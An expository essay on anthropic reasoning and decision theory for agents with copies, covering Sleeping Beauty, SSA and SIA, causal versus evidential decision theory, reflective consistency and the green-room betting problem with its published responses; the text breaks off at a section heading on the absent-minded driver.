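# Anthropic reasoning and reflective consistency: how an agent that may exist in many copies should believe and choose

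## Background: observers, copies and agents that judge their own decision rule

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what an observer may infer from the fact that it exists and finds itself in one situation rather than another. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Both apply to an agent that may have copies. A copy here means an instance of the same agent with matching evidence and reasoning, including the same agent at another time without memory of this one. Such an agent does not know which instance it is, but it can be fairly sure that the other instances will decide as it does. Philosophers disagree about what it should believe and do. Several of the most natural answers lead it to act against the plan it would have made beforehand, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to want a different decision rule.

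### Observation selection effects

Redelmeier and Tibshirani reported in *Nature* that Canadian drivers tend to think the next lane is moving faster, and attributed this belief to psychological illusions. Bostrom (2000) offered a simpler explanation in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster*. Slow traffic bunches up, so the slow lane usually holds more cars. Suppose a stretch of road has thirty cars in the slow lane and ten in the fast one. The next lane really is faster for thirty of the forty drivers. A driver who treats her own view as a random draw from all the drivers' views should therefore assign a 75% probability to being in the slow lane.

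Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, calls a bias of this kind an observation selection effect. It arises because only someone in a position to observe can collect the evidence. His larger example is the origin of life. Humans find that intelligent life evolved on Earth, but they would find this whether such life evolves on most Earth-like planets or on hardly any, so the finding does not favour either hypothesis. However, the existence of an observer does count against a hypothesis that makes it improbable that intelligent life would evolve anywhere.

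There is little dispute when the number of observers is known. In the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* of the same book, Bostrom imagines a world of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. One reason is that if the prisoners all held any other degree of belief, they could be offered a set of bets on which they were certain to lose money as a group. Disputes arise when the hypotheses being tested imply different numbers of observers.

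### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the Monday waking. Beauty knows all this in advance, but nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, what credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) should she have in heads?

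The Sleeping Beauty problem got its name from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Piccione and Rubinstein published a version in 1997 and gave grounds for two different answers without choosing between them. Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) started the present debate with a two-step argument for the answer 1/3.

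Suppose first that Beauty, on waking, learns that the coin landed tails. She is then in either the Monday waking or the Tuesday waking. The two feel alike, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so she should give them equal credence. "Tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" were therefore equally probable for her before she learned the result.

Suppose instead that she learns that it is Monday. The researchers don't need the result of the toss until Monday night, so they could toss the coin then, and her credence should not depend on when they toss it. The coin is fair, so if it has not yet been tossed, her credence that it will land heads should be 1/2. So before she learned this, "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" were also equally probable. The three possibilities are therefore equally probable and sum to 1, and heads is true in only one, so her credence in heads should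 have been 1/3.

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 and defended 1/2. He argued that Beauty was certain on Sunday that she would wake, so waking rules out no possibility, and since the coin is fair, her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Long-run frequencies do not settle the dispute. If the researchers repeat the experiment many times, the coin lands heads in about half of the experiments, but only about a third of all wakings occur in those experiments, and it is unclear whether Beauty should count experiments or wakings.

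Bostrom's incubator case has no sleeper. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, in room 1. On tails it creates two people, in rooms 1 and 2, which look the same from inside. (Bostrom's original swaps heads and tails and uses beards of two colours instead of room numbers.) Someone who wakes in one of the rooms and knows the set-up must ask how the coin landed. Unlike Beauty, this person did not exist before the toss, so she cannot argue that she expected all along to be here.

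### Two rules for credence

Two general rules produce the rival answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you keep the prior probability of each world that contains you, then reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers in that world, called your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, so worlds with more observers in your situation become more probable.

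Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, applies SSA and SIA to Sleeping Beauty, taking all of her wakings as the reference class and counting each waking as a separate observer. Under SSA, heads and tails keep their prior probability of 1/2 each, so the single heads waking receives 1/2 and the two tails wakings receive 1/4 each. Under SIA, all three wakings receive the same weight, because Beauty cannot tell them apart and each occurs with a prior probability of 1/2.

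| Beauty's credence | SSA, all wakings in the class | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once she learns that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row follows from ordinary conditioning. Under SSA, the credence in Monday is 3/4 and the credence in heads and Monday is 1/2, so the credence in heads given Monday is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. Under SIA, it is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. The incubator has the same arithmetic, with people in place of wakings. The credence in heads is 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA, and rises to 2/3 and 1/2 respectively for someone who learns that she is in room 1.

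So each rule has an awkward consequence. A Beauty who follows SSA and learns that it is Monday must be two-thirds confident that a fair coin, which may not have been tossed yet, will land heads. Lewis accepted this. A Beauty who follows SIA goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, and she knows on Sunday that she will. Elga points out that this violates the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that someone who is certain of her credence tomorrow, and expects neither new information nor a mental mishap in between, should already have that credence today. Elga explains that the time has become relevant to her credence in heads. On waking, that credence is 1/2 if she supposes it is Monday and 0 if she supposes it is Tuesday, so her overall credence must lie between the two.

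An agent who conditions in the ordinary way cannot combine the two answers by giving heads a credence of 1/2 on waking and still 1/2 on learning that it is Monday. If Tuesday is possible and Tuesday implies tails, then ruling out Tuesday has to raise the credence in heads. Bostrom uses the same argument in the incubator case. Finding yourself in room 2 would prove that the coin landed tails, so finding yourself in room 1 must be some evidence for heads.

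The choice of reference class complicates this. Take a possible world with prior probability P. Let N be the number of observers in it who belong to the reference class, and n the number who have exactly your evidence. SSA makes your credence in that world proportional to P × n/N, and SIA makes it proportional to P × n. The reference class doesn't affect SIA's answer, as long as it includes every situation you might be in, but it can change SSA's answer a great deal. Suppose the class also contains ten waking moments of other people, who know that they are not Beauty and who are there however the coin lands. Since heads and tails have equal priors, their weights under SSA are the values of n/N, which are 1/11 and 2/12. Beauty's credence in heads then falls from 1/2 to 6/17, or about 0.35. With a hundred such outsiders it is about 0.34, close to the thirder's answer.

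The minimal reference class, at the other extreme, contains only those with exactly your evidence. Then n equals N, and every world that contains you keeps its prior probability. Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 both when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday. Conditioning forbids this pair of credences, so a defender of the minimal class has to explain why Beauty may depart from conditioning. Bostrom's statement of SSA leaves the choice of class open, and he treats the wide-class version as a working assumption that he revises later in the book.

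Bostrom is the source of SSA in its modern form, but he is not a plain halfer. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, argues that both the 1/2 view and the 1/3 view are mistaken and proposes a hybrid of them. He also uses "SIA" in a different sense from the one defined above. In *Anthropic Bias* it is a separate premise, which says that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things equal. He combines this premise with SSA to get the answer of 1/3, and Armstrong, following common usage, calls the combination SIA. Bostrom rejects the premise, in part because it seems to let philosophers settle questions of cosmology without empirical evidence. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, notes that others have found the Sleeping Beauty problem a reason to accept it.

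An agent judges *ex ante* when it uses its prior, before observing anything, and *ex post* when it uses the beliefs it holds after observing its situation. Beauty judges *ex ante* on Sunday and *ex post* after she is woken. In the incubator, nobody exists beforehand, so the *ex ante* judgment has to come from an imagined outsider who knows only that the coin is fair.

### Choosing when a copy is choosing too

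To decide what to do, Beauty needs a theory of choice as well as a credence. If the coin landed tails, she will make the same choice on Tuesday as on Monday, and whether she may take that into account depends on her theory. The two main candidates are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, she chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Under EDT, she chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed, including news about what her copies do.

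Imagine identical twins in separate rooms. They have the same upbringing and habits of thought. Each cares only about her own money and must press one of two buttons. "Give" sends $3 to the other twin, and "Keep" pays $1 to the twin who presses it. Neither can see or influence the other.

A causal agent reasons that she can't control which button her sister presses. Whatever her sister does, she gets a dollar more from pressing Keep than Give, so she presses Keep. Her sister reasons in the same way, and each gets $1. An evidential agent works out how much she should expect to receive given that she presses each button. Let r be the probability that the sisters press the same one. Give then has an expected value of 3r dollars and Keep has one of 3(1 − r) + 1, so Give is better when r is above 2/3. For twins who think alike, r is close to 1, so both press Give and each gets $3.

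Other cases seem to count against EDT. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes a made-up study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of fifty, compared with 10% of those who don't. A second study finds that a certain gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore protects both groups, but deciding to chew it is strong evidence that one carries the gene, so EDT seems to recommend not chewing. Some of its defenders reply that an agent who has noticed her own craving already has this evidence, and that chewing adds nothing to it. Whether or not that reply works, the example shows that an act can be correlated with another fact for different reasons. The twins' choices match because the same reasoning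 produces both, whereas the correlation between chewing and abscesses comes from a gene, which nobody's reasoning produces.

### Agents that judge their own decision rule

Suppose a woman who follows CDT knows that a machine will duplicate her tonight, and that tomorrow the duplicates will face the twins' problem, in which each must press Give or Keep. Before she is duplicated, she can change her decision rule and can calculate the effects of doing so. If she leaves the rule alone, both duplicates will press Keep and receive $1 each. If she replaces it with a rule of pressing Give in this situation, they will receive $3 each. By CDT's own standard, she should therefore replace it.

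An agent is dynamically consistent if, when a situation comes, it makes the choice it planned to make. An agent can fail at this even if it has no copies. For example, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 34% chance of getting to play. Yudkowsky describes how to exploit someone with both preferences. Before the draw that decides whether she plays, she pays a penny to switch from the $2,400 option to the riskier $2,500 one. If she gets to play, she pays another penny to switch back.

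An agent is reflectively consistent if, when it uses its decision rule to judge that same rule, it approves of keeping it. Yudkowsky argues that every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, since it wishes its later self would decide differently, but that an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. His main example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would also take an open box containing $1,000. Once in front of the boxes, a causal agent takes both, because its choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Asked a day before the prediction, the same agent would rewrite itself to take only the closed box, because the rewrite would cause the predictor to put the million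 dollars there.

Causal decision theorists can object that the agent's preferences have not reversed. The agent prefers more money at both times, and an early resolution has an effect that a late choice lacks. This is a fair defence against the charge of dynamic inconsistency, if that means a reversed preference, but it does not answer the charge that the agent would still rather have a different rule.

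EDT has the same defect in other decision problems. Yudkowsky imagines a trial in which half of the subjects unknowingly drink a soda that gives them a hidden desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half drink one that does the same for vanilla. Those who drank the chocolate soda later receive $1 million, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Subjects pick the ice cream that matches their soda 90% of the time. When an evidential agent chooses, she values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she takes chocolate. Before drinking the soda, she would have committed herself to vanilla, because she would then have valued it at $501,000 and chocolate at $500,000.

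An agent's wish to change its decision rule is not always evidence against that rule. Suppose a superintelligence can read an agent's thoughts and threatens to kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. Any sensible agent that could rewrite itself to choose that way would do so. Yudkowsky concludes that testing whether an agent would keep its rule is informative only for problems in which the outcome depends on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. He holds that Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent takes. Gibbard and Harper, two early defenders of CDT, had drawn the opposite conclusion from Newcomb's problem. They argued that if someone is good at predicting irrationality and pays well for it, irrational people will get rich.

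Reflective stability is stronger than reflective consistency. Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as stable in some respect if, given the chance to build a successor or modify its own code, it will build only successors that think as it does in that respect. The standard example of the difference is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. Suppose the level is 10, building another satisficer has an expected utility of 12, and building a maximizer, which always takes the best option, has an expected utility of 50. The satisficer is reflectively consistent because it approves of building a successor like itself, but it is not stable because it would also approve of building the maximizer. A stable agent does not necessarily have good goals, since an agent that wants only paperclips will build only successors that want paperclips.

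For most people these are matters of taste or, at worst, regret. Someone who distrusts her future choices can put money in escrow, or have herself tied to the mast as Ulysses did, but such precautions usually require some sacrifice. An agent with access to its own code can instead change its decision rule. If it follows CDT and expects to meet copies or predictors, it will stop following CDT in its original form, so recommending CDT to it means recommending a theory it will discard. Only an agent that values its way of thinking above any result will keep the rule. Memory loss limits self-modification. On Sunday, Beauty can bind both of her later selves, but on Monday she cannot bind her Tuesday self, who will not remember the commitment.

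Deciding what an agent like Beauty should do requires answering four questions. The first is whether she should use the probabilities of SSA, those of SIA, or the ones she had on Sunday when she wakes. The second is which decision rule she should apply to them. It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour which probabilities and which rule it uses, since, as Armstrong observes, an evidential agent who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent who uses SIA. The third question is whose benefit counts, because it is not obvious that Beauty on Monday would give up a chocolate so that Beauty on Tuesday could have three. The fourth is whether only an exact copy's choices vary with her own, or also those of a twin or of a stranger who reasons in much the same way.

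## The green-room problem, and whether copies are essential to it

In 2009 Yudkowsky published a problem in which an agent who updates on the room she wakes up in goes against the plan she would have made beforehand. It uses a logical coin, a fact that mathematics fixes but the agent does not know, in this case the 256th binary digit of pi. Experimenters will create 20 copies of you. If the digit is 1 (heads), they will put 18 in green rooms and 2 in red. If it is 0 (tails), they will put 2 in green rooms and 18 in red. You know all this, go to sleep, and wake up in a green room.

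### A bet that looks good only after waking

If the coin lands heads, 18 of the 20 copies wake in green rooms, compared with only 2 if it lands tails. Waking in a green room is therefore nine times as likely given heads, so your credence in heads should rise from 50% to 90%.

The experimenters then offer a joint bet to all the copies in green rooms. If they all accept, each copy in a green room receives $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. We assume that you care equally about all your copies and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to you. If the coin landed heads, the copies gain $18 and lose $6, for a total gain of $12. If it landed tails, they gain $2 and lose $54, for a total loss of $52.

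With a credence of 90% in heads, you calculate the expected value of accepting as 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60, so you accept. Before going to sleep, you would have calculated the expected value of accepting in green rooms as 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −$20. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 52/64, or about 81%. Some copies will wake in green rooms however the coin lands, so you know in advance that some of them will have a credence above this threshold and accept a bet that you want them to refuse.

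The two calculations weight the outcomes differently. If every copy who might wake in a green room wrote down the total that acceptance would bring about, eighteen would write a gain of $12 and two a loss of $52, for an average gain of $5.60. But the experimenters pay out each total only once, so the plan gives the two totals equal weight.

Yudkowsky concluded that an agent who updates on this kind of evidence and can rewrite her own decision rule will rewrite it so that she stops updating. He found the argument compelling but disliked what it seemed to imply. An agent who never updates on her own situation seems unable to deny that she is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that random fluctuations assemble for a moment, complete with false memories.

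At first he thought that the agent was counting her companions in the green rooms twice, since a larger number of them raises both the probability of heads and the money won on heads. So he replaced the money with paperclips and made the agent want only that more paperclips exist. If the copies in green rooms accept, the experimenters create one paperclip on heads and destroy three on tails. If the copies disagree, the experimenters destroy five. Before she sees the color of her room, accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip. Once she sees that the room is green, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6.

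The payoff no longer grows with the number of copies, and all the copies want the same thing, so neither selfishness nor altruism can explain the reversal. The number of copies might still count twice in a less obvious way, because each copy credits herself with the whole effect of their joint acceptance. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take responsibility for only a share of that effect.

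SSA and SIA give the same answer here because there are twenty copies however the coin lands. Under SSA, with all twenty copies in the reference class, the weights of heads and tails are in the ratio 18/20 to 2/20. Under SIA, the ratio is 18 to 2. Both give heads a credence of 90%. The credence stays at 50% only with the minimal reference class, which contains just the copies in green rooms.

That 50% credence agrees with the plan in the joint bet, but it does worse in other bets. Suppose each copy in a green room decides only for herself whether to take a bet that pays her $1 on heads and costs her $3 on tails. At 50%, she expects to lose a dollar and refuses. But beforehand she would have wanted the copies in green rooms to accept, because together they would win $18 on heads and lose $6 on tails, an average gain of $6. A copy with a credence of 90% expects to gain 60 cents and accepts.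 A copy with a credence of 50% will also accept if she counts the other copies' winnings and losses as well as her own, so we can't use the plan to judge a credence without knowing how the agent uses it.

### Twenty people and two buckets

Psy-Kosh, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposed a version of Yudkowsky's problem without copies. Twenty ordinary people meet and agree on a strategy. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, and another holds 2 green and 18 red. A logical coin determines which bucket the organiser brings out. Each person takes one marble without showing it to the others. The organiser then offers the joint bet to everyone who holds a green marble, with the same payoffs as before.

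A person who draws green should be 90% confident that the bucket is the mostly green one. This follows from Bayes's theorem without SSA or SIA, because a given person draws green with probability 18/20 from one bucket and 2/20 from the other. Accepting then looks worth $5.60 to the group on average, although the group calculated beforehand that accepting would lose $20 on average.

Ape in the coat (2023), in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, points out that if the reversal justifies not updating on the colour of one's room, it also justifies not updating on the colour of a marble. Hardly anyone would give up ordinary conditioning to avoid the reversal. Yudkowsky himself accepted that the two problems look equivalent and that someone who draws a green marble should have a credence of 90%.

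A later restatement, known on the forum as Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem, also drops the marbles. Ten people who want to save children in Africa go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a coin. On heads, he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider". On tails, he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others, and asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", he gives a charity $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say "nay", he gives it $700 either way. If they disagree, he gives nothing.

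Before the toss, "yea" is worth an average of $550 and "nay" is worth $700, so the ten should agree on "nay". A person who learns that she is a decider should raise her credence in tails from 50% to 90%, and "yea" then seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100, or $910. The better answer therefore seems to change, even though everyone wants the same thing throughout and nobody has lost any memories.

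These versions still share two features with the original. The coin determines how many people face the choice, and the organiser settles one bet for the whole group. Removing either feature removes the reversal. If the organiser asks only one person with a green marble, chosen at random, the chance that he asks a given person is 18/20 × 1/18 with the mostly green bucket and 2/20 × 1/2 with the other, which is 1/20 in both cases. Someone who is asked therefore still gives each bucket a 50% chance and refuses, as she had planned. If he instead settles the whole bet once for each person with a green marble, the group would win 18 × $12 or lose 2 × $52, an average gain of $56, and the best plan would be to accept.

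### What one person's answer can change

The $5.60 is the value of everyone accepting, but a person with a green marble controls only her own answer. Neal (2023), in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, argues that this is the error in the calculation. He keeps the 90% probability and calculates the value of one acceptance.

In Neal's version the bet is off if anyone with a green ball refuses, and the twenty people share the result equally. Let p be the probability that each other person with a green ball accepts, independently of the rest. If the urn is mostly green, 17 others must accept, and if it is mostly red, only one other must. So the expected gain to the group from one person's acceptance, compared with her refusal, is

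0.9 × 12 × p¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52 × p.

If she trusts the others to refuse as agreed, p and the gain are both 0, so she has no reason to break the agreement. The gain is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.955 and positive above that. It reaches $5.60 only when p is 1.

If she is sure the others will accept, she should accept too, even though the bet loses money for the group on average. A commenter on Neal's post argued that she should refuse, then conceded the point. If the other nineteen always accept when they can, the group loses an average of $20 per game if she does so too, but $22.80 if she always refuses. Her refusal has an effect only when she holds a green ball, and she is nine times as likely to hold one when the bet would make money as when it would lose money. The $2.80 difference is the $5.60 multiplied by her one-in-two chance of drawing green. Both of the original figures are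 correct because they measure different changes. One person's switch to acceptance gains the group an average of $5.60 when she holds green and everyone else already accepts, whereas a switch by the whole group loses an average of $20 per game.

The deciders' problem works the same way. If a decider expects any other deciders to say "nay", she should too, because "nay" is worth $700 and "yea" only 0.1 × 100, or $10. If she expects them to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only 0.1 × 700, or $70. Each decider therefore does best by giving the answer she expects from the others, and the meeting beforehand lets them agree on the better one.

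Neal also considers the reverse of the original payoffs, in which the group wins $3 for each red ball and loses $1 for each green one. If everyone with a green ball accepts, the group wins $20 on average. If each of them instead accepts with a probability of about 0.955, the average rises to $21.09. This helps because the bet now makes money when only two people hold green balls, and two people are more likely than eighteen to all accept by chance. Another commenter noted that randomising also helps with the original payoffs if one acceptance is enough to commit the group. The best probability of accepting is then about 0.045, and the group gains about $1.09 on average instead of nothing.

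Someone who expects the others to follow such a plan will find accepting and refusing equally good. Neal admits this is "somewhat disappointing", because under standard theory she may then follow the plan but isn't required to.

Ape in the coat objected that Neal had solved a more convenient problem, because in the original, people coordinate perfectly and are penalized for disagreeing. Neal replied that Yudkowsky mentioned the penalty only to help causal agents, and that it gives people even less reason to break an agreement to refuse. Neal also dismissed exact copies as unrealistic, arguing that nobody would have reason to rerun a program on the same inputs except to guard against hardware faults. Ape in the coat answered that such cases are easy to implement in code.

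Exact copies, realistic or not, weaken Neal's solution. Copies that reason deterministically from the same evidence will all accept or all refuse, so only a causal decision theorist would hold the others' answers fixed while varying her own. An evidential agent takes her own acceptance as conclusive evidence that the others accept. If her credence in heads is 90%, she expects $5.60 from accepting and nothing from refusing, so she accepts and the reversal returns. The problem can be set up without copies, but exact copies remove its easiest solution.

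### "I drew green" and "someone drew green"

Another way to remove the conflict is to keep the joint payoffs and change the probability. In the exchange under Neal's post, Ape in the coat distinguishes between this person seeing green and someone seeing green. A given person has an even chance of drawing green, so her doing so raises the probability of the mostly green bucket to 90%. But someone was certain to draw green from either bucket, so learning that someone did leaves the probability at 50%. In his view, a personal bet should use 90% and the group's joint bet should use 50%. On this view, the mistake is using 90% in the joint calculation. Using 50% gives an expected loss of $20, as in the plan.

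This also works when it is uncertain whether anyone will face the choice. In a version where tails gives only an even chance that anyone holds a green marble, learning that someone does raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. If the group weights the payoffs by 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails, it will rank acceptance and refusal as the plan does, because the plan's weights, 1/2 and 1/4, are in the same ratio. SSA with the minimal reference class gives the same probabilities.

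The blogger dadadarren, in *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* (2024), objects that this gets the order of reasoning backwards. People should use probabilities to decide how to bet, but here the bet seems to determine which probability they use. Ape in the coat replies that both models exist before anyone offers a bet, and that the bet only shows which one is relevant.

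That answers the charge that he picks probabilities to suit the bet, but a harder problem remains. Someone who has drawn green knows that she herself drew green, not just that someone did, and the usual Bayesian rule is to condition on everything one knows. If she should set aside the more specific fact when she answers a joint bet, it is because she is choosing an answer for whoever holds green marbles, both in the case where most are green and in the case where most are red. The argument therefore depends on a view about choice as well as on probability theory.

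### The planner's view and the participant's

In the perspective-based explanation, too, 50% and 90% are both correct, but they belong to different points of view. Gao (2018) had developed this approach for other puzzles in *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*. Gao holds that all reasoning comes from some perspective, that the first-person perspective is the most basic, and that nobody can derive which person she is from a description of the world.

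The 2024 post illustrates the difference with four questions that have uncontroversial answers. An outsider is offered a bet that gains $12 if the urn is mostly green and loses $52 if it is mostly red. She should put the probability of mostly green at 50% and decline. Telling her that some unspecified participant holds a green ball should not change her answer, because she knew that already. A participant who has not yet drawn should also decline a personal bet that pays $1 if the urn is mostly green and costs $3 if it is mostly red. Once she has drawn a green ball, her probability that the urn is mostly green is 90%, and she should take the personal bet. The apparent paradox comes from evaluating the outsider's bet with the participant's probability.

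Three parts of the problem make this mistake easy to miss. The participants share the total equally, so the group's interest and each person's coincide. The unanimity rule combines many decisions into one. The assumption that everyone will reason alike makes a prediction about the others look like a decision on their behalf. According to dadadarren, a joint strategy should prescribe what people do, but the paradoxical argument only describes what they would do if each reasoned from her own position.

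A participant who is still committed to the joint plan therefore refuses after drawing green, because the only information relevant to the plan is that someone holds a green ball. A participant who decides for herself takes the others' choices as given and uses the 90% probability. If all the participants decide for themselves and each assumes that the others will accept, they will all accept. Their assumptions will be correct and each choice will be the best response to the others, but the group will lose money on average. dadadarren does not consider this inconsistent, because people who act for themselves often do worse than people who cooperate.

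This diagnosis identifies a specific step, but it leaves the agent's practical problem unsolved. The paperclip maximizers have no personal interests that conflict with the group's, yet they too can end up with the outcome they all wanted to avoid. For them, the two points of view differ only in whether a maximizer treats herself as choosing her own answer or everyone's. A commenter on the post complained that the diagnosis gives no way to tell which perspective suits which problem. An agent who would switch from the planner's view to the participant's when she drew green would still have a reason to prevent the switch beforehand.

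### Sampling without observers

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, goes further and argues that observers have no special role in such problems. In a standard example from the philosopher John Leslie, an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and five thousand in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should apparently bet on the later one, with a probability of 5,000/5,003. Burock replaces the people with green balls, three in one group and five thousand in another. You hold one ball and don't know which group it came from. The reasoning and the answer are the same, even though the balls are not observers.

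In both cases nobody has said how the selection took place. Burock calls this the indeterminate selection problem, and regards SSA and SIA as proposals for dealing with it when the selected items are observers. Statisticians have studied similar problems for decades under the name "length-biased sampling". In one example, the gaps between buses last either 8 or 16 minutes and are equally common. A passenger who arrives at random is twice as likely to arrive in a long gap as in a short one, so her average wait is 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 4, or 6 minutes and 40 seconds. This is longer than 6 minutes, which is half the average gap. Long gaps gain weight as worlds with many observers do under SIA.

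Whether this correction is appropriate depends on the sampling procedure. Burock imagines one box with a single marble and another with a hundred. If someone picks a box at random and shows you a marble from it, you learn nothing about which box she picked. If she instead picks one marble at random from all the marbles in both boxes, it almost certainly came from the box of a hundred. He calls the first procedure conditional sampling and the second cross-population sampling. Under conditional sampling, a property of the marble can still be evidence if it was not guaranteed in advance. In one of his examples, a coin toss determines whether a person in a red jacket exists alone or alongside a million people in blue ones. Finding that your jacket is red is no evidence about the toss if you already knew it would be red, but it may be evidence if you knew only that you would have a jacket.

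Burock does not discuss the green-room bet, but these distinctions apply directly to Psy-Kosh's marbles. The coin flip first determines the bucket, and each person then draws from it with no guarantee of the colour. Drawing green is therefore evidence, and the credence should be 90%. On this account the probabilities are correct, so the mistake must lie in the choice. Burock offers no theory of choice, and we can't tell from his argument which step of the betting calculation fails.

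Another part of Burock's argument counts against the claim that copies make no difference. He holds that indistinguishable items count as a single outcome under the classical interpretation of probability, which assigns probabilities by counting equally possible cases. He concludes that if observers' experiences are truly indistinguishable, the number of observers does not affect the probability. In the green rooms, eighteen identical copies would then count for no more than two, and the credence would be 50%. The people with marbles have different names and histories, so their credence would still be 90%.

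The principle is too strong as a general rule. If an urn holds 99 white balls that look exactly alike and one black ball, the chance of drawing white is 99%. Burock could reply that a physical draw gives each white ball its own chance of being picked, and that no such draw takes place among copies. But then the argument depends on the lack of a draw, and whether the copies are indistinguishable is irrelevant.

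### When the coin determines how many people exist

All the versions so far contain a fixed number of people, and the coin determines only how many of them face the choice. In Sleeping Beauty and the incubator, the coin also determines the number of wakings or people. To see what difference this makes, we can leave out the red rooms. On heads the experimenters create 18 copies in green rooms, on tails they create 2, and in both cases they offer the paperclip bet.

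| Credence in heads on waking in a green room | SSA, all copies in the class | SIA | SSA, minimal class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies, of whom 18 or 2 are in green rooms | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 18 or 2 copies, all in green rooms | 50% | 90% | 50% |

An agent planning in advance still values acceptance at −1 paperclip. If she follows SIA, she again values it at +0.6 when she wakes, but if she follows SSA, her valuation now stays the same. SSA led her astray before because the copies in red rooms made waking in a green room informative.

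Ordinary probability theory gives a clear answer in a similar case. Twenty volunteers go to sleep, and the organisers toss a coin, then wake 18 randomly chosen volunteers on heads or 2 on tails. A volunteer who wakes should be 90% confident in heads, because she might have stayed asleep, which is equivalent to drawing a red marble. The answer is less obvious for a copy who would otherwise never have existed. SIA treats never being created like staying asleep, and SSA does not. To apply Bayes's theorem, she needs the probability that she would exist given each result of the toss, and a description of the experiment doesn't include it.

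Someone who conditions in the ordinary way can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction, and credences about the marbles obey this principle. Before the draw, each person has an even chance of going to 90% or to 10%, which average to the 50% she started with. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, a post on the same forum, points out that SIA violates this principle, called conservation of expected evidence, in other cases. Beauty's foreseen drop from 1/2 to 1/3 is an example. The post also objects that SSA lets an agent's decisions change the probability of past events. Suppose a woman knows that she is the original and resolves to make 99 copies of herself if a coin that someone has already tossed landed tails. If those copies belong to her reference class, SSA raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 100/101 as soon as she resolves to do this.

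The post's author infers that anthropic probability is not a coherent concept. Those who think anthropic problems are ordinary probability problems can say instead that SSA and SIA misapply probability theory, but they then have to say how to apply it correctly when no one has drawn anything. For dadadarren, the marbles involve a real draw that treats all the participants alike, whereas Sleeping Beauty's wakings involve no such draw, so no credence about which waking she is in can be justified. This view is consistent, but it does not help an agent whose best choice depends on which waking she is in. It is more useful for Boltzmann brains, where dadadarren recommends acting on the assumption that one is not such a brain, because nothing a Boltzmann brain decides will affect its own interests before it vanishes.

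Burock does address worlds of different sizes, treating them as a case of conditional sampling in which the actual universe is already settled and you were guaranteed to observe yourself whichever one it is. Two theories that started out equally probable therefore remain so, even if one implies a trillion times as many observers. A defender of SIA will deny that your existence was guaranteed, and Burock replies that this ignores the reasonable belief that our universe is settled. But the bucket in Psy-Kosh's problem is also settled before anyone draws, and drawing green is still evidence about it. In Burock's two-box example, seeing a marble is not evidence about the box because someone had arranged to show you one whichever box she picked, and nobody made a similar arrangement for you to exist.

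## Keeping the update and counting only one's own act

Neal kept the 90% credence in the green rooms but had each person count only the effect of her own answer. Game theorists had taken the same approach in 1997 to a problem about one forgetful man with no copies. On this view, an agent is right to update on her situation, but she goes wrong if she uses the updated probability and also counts what all her copies do as an effect of her own choice.

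### The absent-minded driver

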